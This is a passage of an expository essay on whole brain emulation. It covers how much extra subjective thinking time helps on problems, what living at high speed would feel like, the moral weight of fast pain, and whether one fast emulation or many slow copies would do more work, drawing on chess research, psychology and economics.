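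### What a few more minutes buy

Chess is well suited to measuring how much extra thinking time helps, because players have fixed time limits and computers can grade their moves. In *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search* (2003), Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a chess program to find blunders in hundreds of slow and rapid games by the same 23 grandmasters. They counted a move as a blunder if it left the player at least a pawn and a half worse off than the best alternative. The grandmasters made about 6.9 blunders per thousand moves in rapid games and about 5.0 in slow tournament games, so having several times as long to think reduced blunders by roughly a quarter.

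Extra time helps weaker chess players too. In a 2012 study by Jerad Moxley, Anders Ericsson and colleagues, players talked aloud while they looked for the best move in test positions. Both experts and less skilled players settled on clearly better moves after a few minutes than the ones they first mentioned, on easy and hard problems alike.

Slow thinking explains little of the difference between a strong chess player and a weak one. Bruce Burns found in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (2004) that results in blitz games, which allow less than 5% of the usual time, accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ordinary ratings. Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon had earlier found that the world champion Garry Kasparov performed only about 100 rating points below his usual level when he played several strong opponents at once and had less time for each move. A player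 with a 100-point advantage scores about 64% against the other, so the extra time helped Kasparov, but much less than his skill did. Other researchers have since found that rating differences predict results less well as the time limit shrinks, which suggests that strong players make good use of slow thought.

Burns's figure is easy to misread because both players lose 95% of their time. Their ranking can stay the same even if both play much worse. The fast woman would gain thinking time while her opponents' time stayed the same.

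Chess programs allow much larger changes in thinking time. Doubling a program's time is usually estimated to add 50 to 70 rating points, enough to score 57 to 60% against the version with half the time. The gain shrinks as thinking time increases. Ernst Heinz, a computer scientist, had a program play thousands of games against copies of itself that searched one half-move deeper, and reported in 2001 that each extra half-move added less strength than the one before. A thousand-fold speed-up, or ten doublings, would therefore add less than the 500 to 700 points that a constant gain would give, which is about the gap between a good club player and a grandmaster.

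The gains from speed must level off at some point in a game that has a perfect strategy. Hutter gives the example of noughts and crosses, where a perfect player can't improve at any speed. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but no computer can search far enough to find it, so programs can only get closer. He notes that many algorithms give better answers the longer they run. On simple, well-defined problems, some of these would eventually reach the best answer, but on realistic problems that involve learning, they tend to stop improving before they reach it.

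### Getting stuck

Chess players mainly compare moves they already see. Many other problems require an idea the person hasn't had yet, and extra time helps less with those. In 1987, Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe asked people to rate every fifteen seconds how close they felt to solving a problem. On algebra problems, the ratings rose fairly steadily. On puzzles that need a sudden insight, they stayed low until just before the answer came. The ratings measured how close people felt rather than their actual progress, but they suggest that people working on insight puzzles can't tell whether another hour would help.

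Putting a problem aside and coming back to it helps people solve it, but only a little. *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?* (2009), by Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod, combined 117 studies of such breaks and found an average benefit of 0.29 standard deviations. That would lift an average solver to about the 61st percentile of those who had no break. The breaks were mostly short, and the benefit varied a good deal with the kind of problem. A fast mind would lose little outside time to breaks, since a night's rest takes under three seconds at k = 10,000.

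An experiment by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) shows why hard work alone may fail. They gave strong chess players a position with a well-known way to win in five moves and a less familiar way to win in three. The players found the familiar win and then looked for a shorter one. They said they were searching the whole board, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. When the researchers changed the position so that the familiar win no longer worked, strong players found the short one.

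The arithmetic of long searches depends heavily on whether this happens. Suppose each subjective year of work gives the woman one chance in a thousand of solving a problem. If the years are independent, her chance of success after n years is

q = 1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 63% after a thousand years and over 99% after five thousand. At k = 10,000, five thousand years take six months, so problems on which a normal career would almost certainly be wasted become a fairly safe bet. If instead she spends most of those years going over the same few ideas, the later ones add almost nothing and q levels off far below certainty.

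### From minutes to years

None of these experiments lasted longer than a few hours, so extending their results to centuries is guesswork. They probably understate the value of extra years, because a player with years rather than minutes can learn new things as well as use what she already knows, and chess players improve far more through study than through longer thinking at the board. But they may overstate the value of long thought, because the players always had a position with a good move in it.

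Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's last theorem from 1986 to 1994 and proved it. At k = 1,000, those eight years would take less than three days. But for part of that time he relied on a method that Matthias Flach published only after Wiles had begun, and he closed the last gap with Richard Taylor's help. To finish in three days, he would have had to invent for himself everything that other people gave him during those eight years. Albert Einstein spent roughly his last thirty years looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism and never found a successful one. Physicists were still discovering the forces inside the atomic nucleus at the time, and he largely left them out. Another three hundred years with the same ideas and evidence probably would not have helped.

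Problems within a field also tend to get harder as people solve the easy ones. A physicist in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion describes this for graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiments, which won a Nobel Prize, were fairly simple. Some years later, a publishable experiment meant stacking several perfect sheets with wires in exact positions and then destroying whatever they rested on. The physicist had done one of the easy experiments and could never do one that easy again. A fast mind would also use up the easy results in its field, perhaps within an afternoon.

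### What a thousand years of thought would improve

Speed should help most reliably in work where the woman can recognise a right answer, such as proofs, computer programs, translations and many engineering designs. She can fail a thousand times, keep the one attempt that succeeds, and check it as often as she likes. Speed should also reliably help her learn what other people already know, since they have shown that a human mind can learn it. Given enough time, she could become expert in dozens of subjects.

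More thinking time improves a judgement based on fixed evidence only up to a point. If an uploaded person has to predict an election from ten opinion polls, spending a day studying how the polls were done will help, and a year may help slightly more. After that, the remaining uncertainty is about how people will vote. Sandberg expects lack of information to become the usual limit on fast decisions, as computing speeds up but information arrives no faster. Studying the same ten polls for another thousand years might even make her prediction worse, if she began to mistake chance patterns for real ones.

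There may also be problems she could never even start on, because they require a concept her brain can't form or more items in mind at once than it can hold. The example of the dog makes this possibility hard to dismiss, although nobody has identified a clear human case. If such a problem exists, extra speed would not help her solve it, and she couldn't reliably tell it from one that was merely very hard. A change to the brain itself, such as a larger working memory, might help. She could use her extra time to design that change, but the resulting mind would no longer be the same one run faster.

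## What would it be like to live at high speed, and would the person stay the same?

The estimates of what the woman in the thought experiment could achieve assume that she can keep working for subjective decades or centuries. Nobody has lived like that, but in an 1860 talk to entomologists in St Petersburg, the biologist Karl Ernst von Baer imagined people who live a thousand times faster than we do and experience in 29 days everything we see and feel in 80 years. They would see the moon wax and wane once and would know of other seasons only from what others told them.

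The psychologist William James took up the idea in 1890, imagining someone who could notice 10,000 separate events in a second instead of about ten. The sun would seem to stand still, and a child born in winter would believe in summer only as we believe in the heat of the coal age. Someone a thousand times slower than us would see mushrooms appear instantly and the sun shoot across the sky. James thought summers and winters would pass like quarters of an hour for the slower person, but at that speed each would seem to last a little over two hours.

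Both men kept the number of impressions in a life roughly fixed, so the fast people they imagined died young. An emulation has no such limit. At k = 1,000, the woman would see the world as von Baer's 29-day people do, but she would live 80,000 subjective years in 80 outside years.

### The ordinary world at a thousand times speed

At k = 1,000, one outside second lasts about 17 subjective minutes. A smile that takes half a second to form would take eight minutes to her, and a rifle bullet would seem to move more slowly than a person walks. Many electric lamps flicker a hundred times a second, too fast for us to notice, but she would see them brighten and dim every ten seconds.

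Sound would be stranger. A friend's voice would take almost nine subjective seconds to cross a three-metre room. It would also be far too low to hear, as von Baer realised. A voice that vibrates 200 times a second would vibrate once every five subjective seconds. Her ears would respond to ultrasound instead, though air absorbs most of that within a short distance. Engineers could correct the pitch by sending each frequency to the right part of her simulated ear, but a three-second sentence would still last 50 minutes. It would be better to wait for the recording and play it at her own speed.

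### How long would an hour feel?

There is an argument that an outside hour at k = 1,000 would feel like 1,000 hours. Suppose she sits through a dull lecture in a virtual world that runs at her speed. Her brain goes through the same states in the same order as it would at k = 1, so she gets bored at the same sentence and says afterwards that the lecture felt endless. If an hour's worth of brain activity feels like an hour at any speed, then an outside hour, which contains 1,000 such hours, would feel like about six weeks.

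Raising k speeds up everything in the brain equally, which is different from making a person misjudge the time. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a stimulant that makes thoughts race, so that more time seems to have passed than really has. The drug probably doesn't speed up the brain's basic operations much, but it makes the person jump between thoughts more often.

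The argument is convincing about what she would say and do, but it is less clear what it establishes about how the time feels. James warned that having feelings one after another is not the same as feeling that they follow one another. At any moment she is directly aware of only the last few seconds, and she knows about the rest of the six weeks from memory. *Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen, 2025) distinguishes such judgements about elapsed time from felt duration. If someone is in pain for six minutes and always believes it was five, the mistake doesn't make the pain any better.

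He also points out that a fast mind in its usual surroundings would not feel time passing slowly, any more than a hummingbird presumably does. He considers two theories of what felt duration is, and they give different answers about what would make an emulation's hour longer than ours.

On the first theory, time seems slow when we notice that our thoughts are moving quickly compared with events around us. This may be why time seems slow in accidents. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. The woman would have an extreme form of this experience if she watched the physical world. In a virtual world that kept pace with her thoughts, time would feel normal.

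On the second theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and an event feels longer if it fills more of them. Felt duration would then rise in proportion to k. Some experiments on vision support the existence of frames. Michael Herzog and colleagues showed people a stream of lines with small sideways shifts. Two opposite shifts cancelled out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. But when the researchers put shifts at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the last two were closer together. We would expect this if the brain collects information for a fixed period and then starts again. Not everyone accepts this interpretation, and it concerns vision, which may not work like the rest of experience.

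Running at high k also differs from being in an accident in what a person can see. When Chess Stetson, David Eagleman and colleagues dropped volunteers backwards into a net, the volunteers remembered the fall as longer than it was but showed no sign of being able to see faster changes than usual. An emulation with a fast enough camera would see details that ordinary people miss.

### Does an hour of fast pain count a thousand times more?

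Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose a "Principle of Subjective Rate of Time", which states that where the duration of an experience matters morally in its own right, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts." They don't argue for it, but they give cases that require a decision. A four-year prison sentence for an upload running at k = 1,000 could mean 4,000 subjective years, or four subjective years served in a day and a half. If a fast mind and an ordinary person are both in pain, a doctor who follows the principle should treat the fast mind first, other things being equal.

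Mogensen disagrees. He thinks that if two pains are equally intense and last equally long by the clock, the one that feels longer is not worse for that reason. On his view, an outside hour of pain at k = 1,000 counts as one hour.

He argues from the two theories of felt duration. If time feels slow because thoughts move quickly compared with events, he sees no reason that this should make a pain worse. Racing thoughts might make the pain more intense, but intensity is separate from duration.

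The frame theory looks more favourable to the principle, because a fast mind has more frames of pain per hour. Mogensen asks why the number of frames should matter. If each frame counts as one unit of pain, it is hard to say how to count the pain of a mind whose experience is continuous. Counting each unbroken stretch as a single unit would make eight hours of pain no worse than one second.

He finds one version in which more frames clearly would be worse. Suppose that pain is not on all the time but comes in bursts of x milliseconds, with unconscious gaps of y milliseconds that the person doesn't notice. More frequent bursts would fill in the gaps. But once the gaps are gone there is nothing left to fill, so the pain can get worse by a factor of at most

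1 + y/x.

If bursts of pain and the gaps between them are equally long, the pain can become at most twice as bad. It could become a thousand times worse only if, at ordinary speed, it occupied no more than a thousandth of the time. Even then, it would be worse because it took up more outside time, the measure Mogensen defends.

Many people find a different argument for the principle more persuasive. Mogensen imagines that tiny probes record all of Simone's brain activity from birth to death, and that people later run the recording as a simulation at various speeds. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades. Each simulated Simone has the same experiences in the same order and can't tell how fast she is running. According to the argument, their lives surely contain equal amounts of pleasure and pain.

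Mogensen replies that we can't say two lives are indistinguishable until we have decided which moments to compare. Half an hour after the start, one Simone may be middle-aged and the other a newborn, and their experiences would be easy to tell apart. We could instead compare moments when they are the same age, but that already assumes that subjective time is the right measure. If we allow any way of matching moments, a constant pain that lasts two seconds can be matched, moment by moment, with one that lasts one second, yet the longer pain is surely worse.

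This example refutes the general rule that indistinguishable pains are equally bad, but it doesn't settle Simone's case. If the brain runs at the same speed during both pains, the two-second pain involves twice as much brain activity, so someone who counts subjective time would also consider it worse. A fair test would spread the same brain activity over two seconds instead of one, and it is far from obvious that this would make the pain worse.

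Measuring pain by outside time also has strange consequences for slow emulations. At 1/120 of ordinary speed, a one-hour headache would last five days and, on Mogensen's view, be 120 times as bad. When engineers lower a chip's clock speed, signals still cross the circuits as fast as before, and only the waits between steps get longer. A reader of *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's summary of his paper, objects that such a wait matters no more than a period of unconsciousness.

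We can combine this objection with Mogensen's account of bursts. Suppose the woman feels pain only while the chip is carrying out a step. Slowing its clock from k = 1,000 to k = 1 then adds idle time but no pain, so an outside hour at the higher speed contains 1,000 times as much pain, even if we measure the pain in ordinary clock time. But if engineers reach k = 1,000 by installing faster transistors, each step gets shorter and the hour contains no more pain than it did at k = 1. It would be odd if the badness of her headache depended on how the engineers changed the chip's speed, which is a good reason to measure it by brain activity.

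Mogensen presents his argument as a challenge and accepts that a better theory of felt duration might meet it. The same question arises for animals on a smaller scale. Most people stop seeing a lamp flicker at around 60 flashes a second, while the pied flycatcher, a small bird, can see flicker at up to 146. Jason Schukraft, whose research on animals inspired the paper, estimated a 70% chance that species differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally. Mogensen's summary gives a figure of 10 to 30%, which he doesn't regard as very stable.

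Even if he is right about pain, a four-year sentence by the outside clock could still be unfair to someone at k = 1,000. Over 4,000 subjective years, the prisoner would forget her family, lose her skills and give up her plans. These losses depend on how much happens in her mind, however we measure pain.

### Waiting for an answer

She could suffer some of the same losses without being in prison, because ordinary people would take so long to reply to her.

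| What she is waiting for | Outside time | Subjective wait at k = 1,000 | Subjective wait at k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short spoken answer | 3 seconds | 50 minutes | 35 days |
| A reply to a text message | 5 minutes | 3.5 days | 9.5 years |
| An email answered the next day | 1 day | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |

In the online debate about Cannell's proposal, one reader predicted that a person at k = 1,000,000 would go mad, comparing the experience to years of solitary confinement, which many people regard as torture. Cannell answered that writers shut themselves away for long periods and that some people have a monastic temperament. The reader replied that hardly anyone has gone ten years without human contact, and at that speed ten years for the uploaded person would take less than six minutes of ordinary time.

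Research on prisoners gives some support to the view that isolation is harmful. In 1983 the psychiatrist Stuart Grassian described panic, confusion and hallucinations among 14 isolated prisoners in Massachusetts, though they were suing over their treatment and had reason to stress the harm. Fatos Kaba and colleagues reported in 2014 that 7% of admissions to New York City's jails involved solitary confinement, but that this group accounted for 53% of acts of self-harm. Some of that difference may exist because the jails isolated prisoners who were already more likely to harm themselves. A Colorado study led by Maureen O'Keefe followed prisoners for a year and found that those in isolation did not generally get worse, a result that critics attributed to flaws in its questionnaires and comparison groups.

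People also vary widely in how they respond to isolation. Albert Woodfox spent more than 40 years in solitary confinement in Louisiana, studied law there, and wrote a memoir after his release in 2016. He could sometimes talk to prisoners in nearby cells, which the woman could not do if she were the only fast mind. At k = 1,000,000, she would live through 40 years in 21 minutes of ordinary time.

Unlike a prisoner, she could end her isolation by slowing down whenever she wanted company, if her operators allowed it, but she would lose much of her speed advantage. Suppose she runs at k = 1,000 but spends one hour of each subjective week talking to ordinary people at k = 1. The other 167 hours take ten minutes of outside time, and the conversation takes an hour, so her average speed-up for the week is 144. Raising her top speed to k = 1,000,000 increases the average to just under 168, a limit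 it can't reach at any top speed.

### A fast world and fast company

Cannell's better answer was to give her a virtual world and other fast people to share it with. He pointed out that if one such mind is possible, so are two or three. She could have friends, go for walks and argue over dinner, and the slowness of ordinary people would be a minor inconvenience, like slow mail.

How well this works depends on k, because of the slow computers Cannell described. At k = 1,000 she would wait about a second for each new picture, compared with 17 minutes at k = 1,000,000. Cannell accepted that at the higher speed she might have only a text terminal.

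Having too little to see and touch could be harmful in itself. In the early 1950s, psychologists at McGill University paid students $20 a day to lie in a small room with frosted goggles over their eyes and cuffs over their hands. Most gave up within a few days, and many saw things that weren't there. A fast emulation with nothing but text could read, but it might have less to see and touch than those students did. Specially built circuits could give the emulation a richer world, but they would need more hardware. Until someone builds them, running at hundreds or low thousands of times brain speed looks much easier to live with than running at a million times.

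A few companions may not be enough either. Alexander Stahn and colleagues scanned members of a nine-person crew before and after 14 months at an Antarctic station, and found that a part of the brain involved in forming memories had shrunk by about 7%. The group was tiny, and the monotony, the darkness or something else could have caused the change. Still, the volunteers were healthy and had company, and their stay was much shorter than the ones proposed for her.

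Isolation can harm the work as well as the person doing it. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the essayist Gwern argues that researchers depend on other people to question their ideas. Without that, they pursue unproductive ideas, make small but fatal mistakes and reinvent what people in other fields already know. A small group helps, but its members can all become attached to the same bad idea. He expects that academics who shut themselves away for a thousand years would mostly waste their time.

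### The cost in years lived

Gwern's essay is about a room in the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z* where time runs 365 times faster, so a year passes inside during one day outside. Anyone who uses the room still ages a full year for each day that passes outside. A student could leave after a few weeks with a dozen doctorates, but she would have spent the best decades of her life in what amounts to a prison. She could have lived the same number of years outside, with better food and her friends around her. Gwern concludes that the room would mainly suit people in a race, such as a hedge fund that wants a year's lead over its competitors.

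He thinks an emulation escapes most of these drawbacks. It can send messages out, switch to other work while it waits, and slow down to ordinary speed. Above all, it has no body that ages, so earning twelve doctorates needn't take up a large part of its life.

That removes one kind of ageing. But the woman's brain would still change with everything she learned and did, because learning requires such change. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts that these changes would eventually make an emulation's mind too inflexible to compete with younger ones, after a career of perhaps one or two subjective centuries. He compares minds to large computer programs, which become harder to modify as programmers add to them, until it is easier to start again.

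### Do minds wear out or fill up?

Whether Hanson is right depends partly on why people's thinking changes with age. Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine tested nearly 50,000 people online and reported in 2015 that abilities peak at very different ages. Speed on a simple coding task peaked at around 18 or 19, short-term memory at about 25, the ability to read emotions from people's eyes in the forties or fifties, and vocabulary in the sixties or later. The study compared people of different ages, so some of the differences may come from schooling rather than ageing.

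Chess measures several abilities together. Anthony Strittmatter and colleagues used a computer to grade moves from more than 24,000 professional games played since 1890. Players improved quickly until their early twenties, peaked at about 35, and declined noticeably after 45. They were presumably still learning from experience at that age, but some other change outweighed the gain.

Some of that is clearly bodily wear. Min Wang, Amy Arnsten and colleagues recorded from the brains of monkeys as they remembered the position of a spot for a few seconds. The cells that hold such memories fired less in old monkeys than in young ones. Drugs that corrected the chemistry around the cells partly restored the firing. The drugs didn't erase anything the monkeys had learned, so experience can't have caused the part of the decline that they reversed. Engineers could leave this kind of damage out of an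 emulation.

Other changes may come from learning. Michael Ramscar and colleagues argued in 2014 that older people are slower to find a word partly because they know more words to search through. His team trained a computer model on more and more text, and it slowed down in similar ways although nothing in it wore out. Older people are also worse at memorising pairs of unrelated words, which Ramscar attributes to a lifetime of reading that has taught them those words don't belong together. Critics think the model explains only part of the slowing. But that part would continue in an emulation, and it would affect a woman with 500 subjective years of experience far more than anyone alive.

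She is unlikely to run out of storage. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory tests that people retain about a billion bits in a lifetime. At one bit each, the brain's 100 trillion synapses would have room for 100,000 lifetimes. The brain probably needs many synapses for each memory, so the real figure would be much smaller. The greater danger seems to be interference, in which old habits get in the way of new ones and similar memories become hard to tell apart.

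Her skills would also improve more and more slowly. On many tasks, each doubling of practice cuts the time a person needs by a roughly constant percentage. If that pattern held over centuries, going from 500 to 1,000 years of experience would bring the same percentage gain as going from one year to two. For work she already does well, the later centuries would mostly add to her output rather than her skill.

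This suggests that a healthy emulation could work well for much longer than a human career, especially where knowledge matters more than quick learning. Hanson's guess of one or two centuries is reasonable, but we have no evidence from humans past about a hundred years, and nobody has observed a brain that kept learning without its body growing old.

### Would she still be the same person?

People change a good deal even in an ordinary life. Mathew Harris and colleagues traced 174 Scots whose teachers had rated their personalities at age 14, and asked them to rate themselves on the same traits at 77. The two sets of ratings were almost uncorrelated. Teachers and 77-year-olds may judge differently, so the true change was probably smaller. At k = 1,000, the woman would live through those 63 years in 23 days, and through a thousand years in one year.

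This matters to anyone who sends her on a long project. She might agree on Monday to spend 500 years on a disease and by the following month care about something else. She might not expect to change so much. When Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson questioned more than 19,000 people, respondents of every age reported having changed more over the past ten years than they expected to change over the next ten.

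Whether the woman at the end would be the same person depends on what makes someone the same over time. The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished direct connections, such as remembering a particular day or still holding an old intention, from the chain of overlapping connections that links each day to the next. After a thousand years the chain would be unbroken, but she might have few direct connections left to her first 40 years. Parfit thought what matters in survival can come in degrees. On that view, a very long fast run would gradually replace her with a successor.

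### Starting again from a saved copy

Unlike people, an emulation can be reset to a time before she grew bored, picked up bad habits or changed her loyalties. Her operators can save her state when she is rested and keen to start, run her for a subjective week or for 20 years, keep what she has produced, and then start the saved version again.

Restarting also erases what the woman has learned. She remembers nothing since that morning and has to rely on notes. Suppose each run lasts 20 subjective years and produces results that take a year to learn. The second run starts with a year of catching up, the third with two, and each later run with one more. By the twenty-first run, she spends all 20 years learning what her predecessors did. The first 20 runs contain 400 subjective years, but only 210 of them are new work. Better textbooks would help, as they do for human students, but restarting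 would still prevent one mind from following a line of thought for 500 years.

Her operators could instead save her again later, once she had mastered a field but before she became set in her ways. They would have to guess when that was. Each later save would preserve more of her knowledge but also more of her bad habits, and restarting her from it couldn't remove any flaw she already had when it was made.

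Each restart also discards the person who did the work. Losing a week might seem to her like forgetting a dull week, and Hanson expects many emulations to see the end of a short run that way. Losing twenty years is harder to dismiss, because by then she may have friends the saved version has never met and may not want to stop so that a younger self can take her place. The consent she gave on the first morning came from a version of her that had not yet lived those years.

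Hanson suggests that emulations could retire to a slower speed instead. Twenty subjective years at k = 1,000 take about a week, so a year of restarts would leave about 50 retired women. If power rises in proportion to speed, running all of them at k = 1 would take about 5% as much power as running the one still working, though each would need enough memory to hold a whole brain.

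## Is it better to run one copy fast or many copies at ordinary speed?

The computing power that runs the woman in the thought experiment at k = 1,000 could instead run 1,000 copies of her at k = 1. Either way, her operators get 1,000 subjective years of work per outside year. The one fast woman would live those years one after another, while the copies would live one year each, all at the same time.

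The copies have the advantage of ageing more slowly in outside time. If Hanson is right that a mind becomes too inflexible to compete after one or two subjective centuries, the fast woman reaches that point in five to ten weeks. Each copy ages only a year in an outside year, and can chat with ordinary people without waiting a subjective 50 minutes for an answer. It is harder to say whether the copies would get as much done, because that depends on the hardware and the work.

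### What a copy costs

Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains how Hanson thinks about the cost. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice as much computing power, but about the same amount of memory, because her brain has the same contents at any speed. Let a be the cost of an hour's computing for one copy at ordinary speed, and m the cost of an hour's memory for one brain. A copy at speed k then costs

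a × k + m

per outside hour. One woman at k = 1,000 costs 1,000a + m, and 1,000 copies at k = 1 cost 1,000a + 1,000m. The computing bill is the same, and the copies cost 999m more.

Hanson estimated that computing and memory would cost the same for an emulation running at about one ten-billionth of human speed, with a range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth. On the middle estimate, the memory cost m is a ten-billionth of the human-speed computing cost a, so the extra memory needed for many copies adds a negligible one part in ten billion to the total cost.

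The formula also shows why very slow copies save little. As long as computing makes up most of the cost, halving the speed nearly halves the bill. At the speed where computing costs as much as the fixed cost m, the bill is 2m. Halving the speed from there lowers the bill to 1.5m, halving it again lowers it to 1.25m, and no speed brings it below m. Hanson therefore expects the slowest emulations to run at around the speed where the two costs are equal. A retired emulation at a ten-billionth of human speed would experience a thousand outside years as about three seconds.

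These estimates use general prices for processors and memory, but a running brain model needs fast memory close to the processors, which costs far more. Storing one brain's synapses would take about 1.3 million of the Graphcore chips that hold the speed record for simulating the cortical microcircuit, regardless of how fast the brain runs, so 1,000 copies would need 1.3 billion. If a whole brain could run on these chips as fast as the microcircuit did, which is unlikely, a copy at k = 1 would leave its chips idle 96% of the time.

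Dedicated hardware makes the difference even larger, because the hardware best suited to high speeds is bad at running many copies. A machine like Cannell's, with a separate memristor for every synapse, has room for only one brain. Its owner could slow that brain down but couldn't divide the machine among 1,000 slower ones.

The formula fails at high speeds because faster chips usually need a higher voltage, so a is no longer constant. If the voltage has to rise in proportion to the clock speed, doubling the speed quadruples the energy per operation. Two copies at half the speed would then do the same total work for a quarter of the energy. Spreading one brain over more chips can also slow it down, as happened when the microcircuit went from four chips to eight. Separate copies exchange no spikes, so 1,000 machines can run 1,000 brains even if nobody can join them into one machine that runs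 a single brain 1,000 times faster.

Between these extremes, up to Hanson's "top cheap" speed, a subjective hour should cost about the same at any speed, so the choice should depend on the kind of work.

### Which work divides

Sandberg analyses such choices by finding the task's critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. Extra workers can shorten everything except that chain.

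His example of work that divides well is adding up a list of numbers. Suppose the list has 1,048,576 numbers and each addition takes five seconds. The woman at k = 1,000 finishes in about 87 minutes. A thousand copies at ordinary speed can each add about 1,049 numbers, then combine their subtotals in pairs over ten more rounds. They finish in about 88 minutes, if passing the subtotals along takes no time.

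The critical path matters more in shorter tasks. With a list of only 1,024 numbers, the fast woman finishes in five seconds. The copies still need ten rounds, or 50 seconds, and most of them have nothing to do after the first round.

Sandberg contrasts this with computing the paths of three bodies, such as stars, that attract one another. Their positions determine the forces between them, and the forces determine where they will be a moment later. Apart from special cases, nobody knows a practical way to find their positions after a million steps without working through the steps. Three copies could each calculate the pull between one pair of stars, so a team of 1,000 might go up to three times as fast as one copy, but the other 997 wouldn't help. If each step takes a minute by hand, a million steps take almost two years at k = 1 and under 17 hours at k = 1,000.

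In principle, the fast woman can always match the copies by doing each one's minute of work in turn, finishing all 1,000 within the same outside minute. The copies can't match her when each step needs the result of the last. *Superintelligence 5* concludes that a single fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well. Its example is looking up a fact online. A person working ten times faster finds it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching separately find it only a little sooner than one.

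The summary mentions a possible exception, which is that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches, but it adds that one fast mind could vary its approach over time. Copies of one woman start with little of this variety, so the exception hardly applies to them.

A more serious problem is that a person can't switch between 1,000 lines of thought every minute without losing track. If 1,000 customers want to talk to her at once, 1,000 copies can each hold one conversation, but the fast woman would have to remember where she had left off in each. She could finish with one customer before starting the next only if the customer could talk at her speed. *The Age of Em* similarly predicts that fast emulations will coordinate more tasks and slow ones will do fewer tasks better. Copies also have an advantage when the work is spread around the world, because each can run near its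 own task.

### More workers on one problem

Most work can be only partly divided among workers, whether they are people or copies of one mind. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers have to learn the project from people who would otherwise be working on it, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 499,500 for a thousand.

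Copying would solve part of Brooks's problem. If the operators copy the woman after she has learned the project, each new copy knows it as well as she does and needs no training. But the copies start to diverge at once. After a month, each has written code that the other 999 haven't seen, and they have to explain it to one another like any other team.

In growth economics, the usual assumption is that n researchers produce new knowledge at a rate proportional to

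n^λ,

where λ measures how well research effort adds up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. A lower value means they partly duplicate one another's work, which economists call stepping on toes. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the published estimates and found an average of about 0.2. At that value, 1,000 times the input yields only about four times the output, and it takes 32 times the input to double the output. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use 3/4 in a paper about AI, which makes 1,000 times the researchers worth about 178 times the output.

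The gap between 4 and 178 shows how little anyone knows about λ. Sequeira and Neves found some evidence of publication bias, and estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research input by labour. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) say the low average could mean that research effort is hard to parallelise. They also warn that research input and output are both hard to measure. Studies use money or staff numbers for input, and patents or productivity for output.

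These figures describe whole economies, and a team of copies working on one problem would differ in several ways. When a country trains many more scientists, the later ones may be less able than the first, but the thousandth copy is as able as the original. Copies with one employer also needn't race one another. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, a reader points out that Watson and Crick were racing other groups to the structure of DNA, and that anyone with the right tools would probably have found it within months. A single manager in charge of them all could have told most of those groups to work on something else. But copies are likely to think of the same ideas in the same order, so they may duplicate more work than strangers would unless someone assigns them different approaches.

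The same reader counted significant advances in four historical lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much. The reader blames a shortage of attention, since a field's researchers can read only so many papers a year and mostly read a few famous ones. Others reply that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries, and doubt that science would advance as fast today if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

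If attention is the bottleneck, one fast woman should do much better than 1,000 copies, because she already knows her own results and doesn't have to look them up in a journal. If the easy discoveries have run out, that hurts both options equally. Counting past discoveries can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same decline.

### Train once, then copy

Each human worker has to learn a trade separately. Hanson told Gizmodo that with emulations, one could train a single good lawyer and then make a billion of them. If training takes ten subjective years and the operators then make 1,000 copies, the training averages less than four subjective days per copy.

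Learning usually has to happen in order, so the trainee should run fast. At k = 1,000, her ten years of training take under four outside days. The operators can then divide the same hardware among 1,000 trained copies, if it has enough memory. Doing both is better than either option alone for any job that requires long preparation and then a lot of separate work.

With many copies, operators could also try training methods with uncertain results. *The Age of Em* points out that employers would want trainees to vary a lot in how well they turn out, since they can copy the best one and retire the rest, but would want workers to vary little. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagines teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods, testing them, and using the best as the template for the next generation. A single fast copy couldn't run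 that experiment on herself, because she would no longer be a beginner after the first course.

For short jobs, Shulman suggests restarting the woman for every task from a copy saved when she was most alert. People do less when they are tired, distracted or bored, and nothing while they sleep. Shulman thinks this could make an emulation several times as productive on tasks that take less than an hour. Hanson calls copies that last at most a working day "spurs". In *The Age of Em* he estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three, though whatever they learn on the job is lost.

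Merging copies would avoid that waste, but nobody knows how to do it. If it worked, a thousand copies could each learn a different subject in a year, and the merged woman would know all of them. But each copy would have changed many of the same synapses for different reasons, and averaging the changes could spoil all the skills at once. Hanson also warns in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman's paper, that copies adapted to different jobs may be hard to combine. An employer who instead keeps one common version gets a worker who is decent at everything but worse at each task than a specialist.

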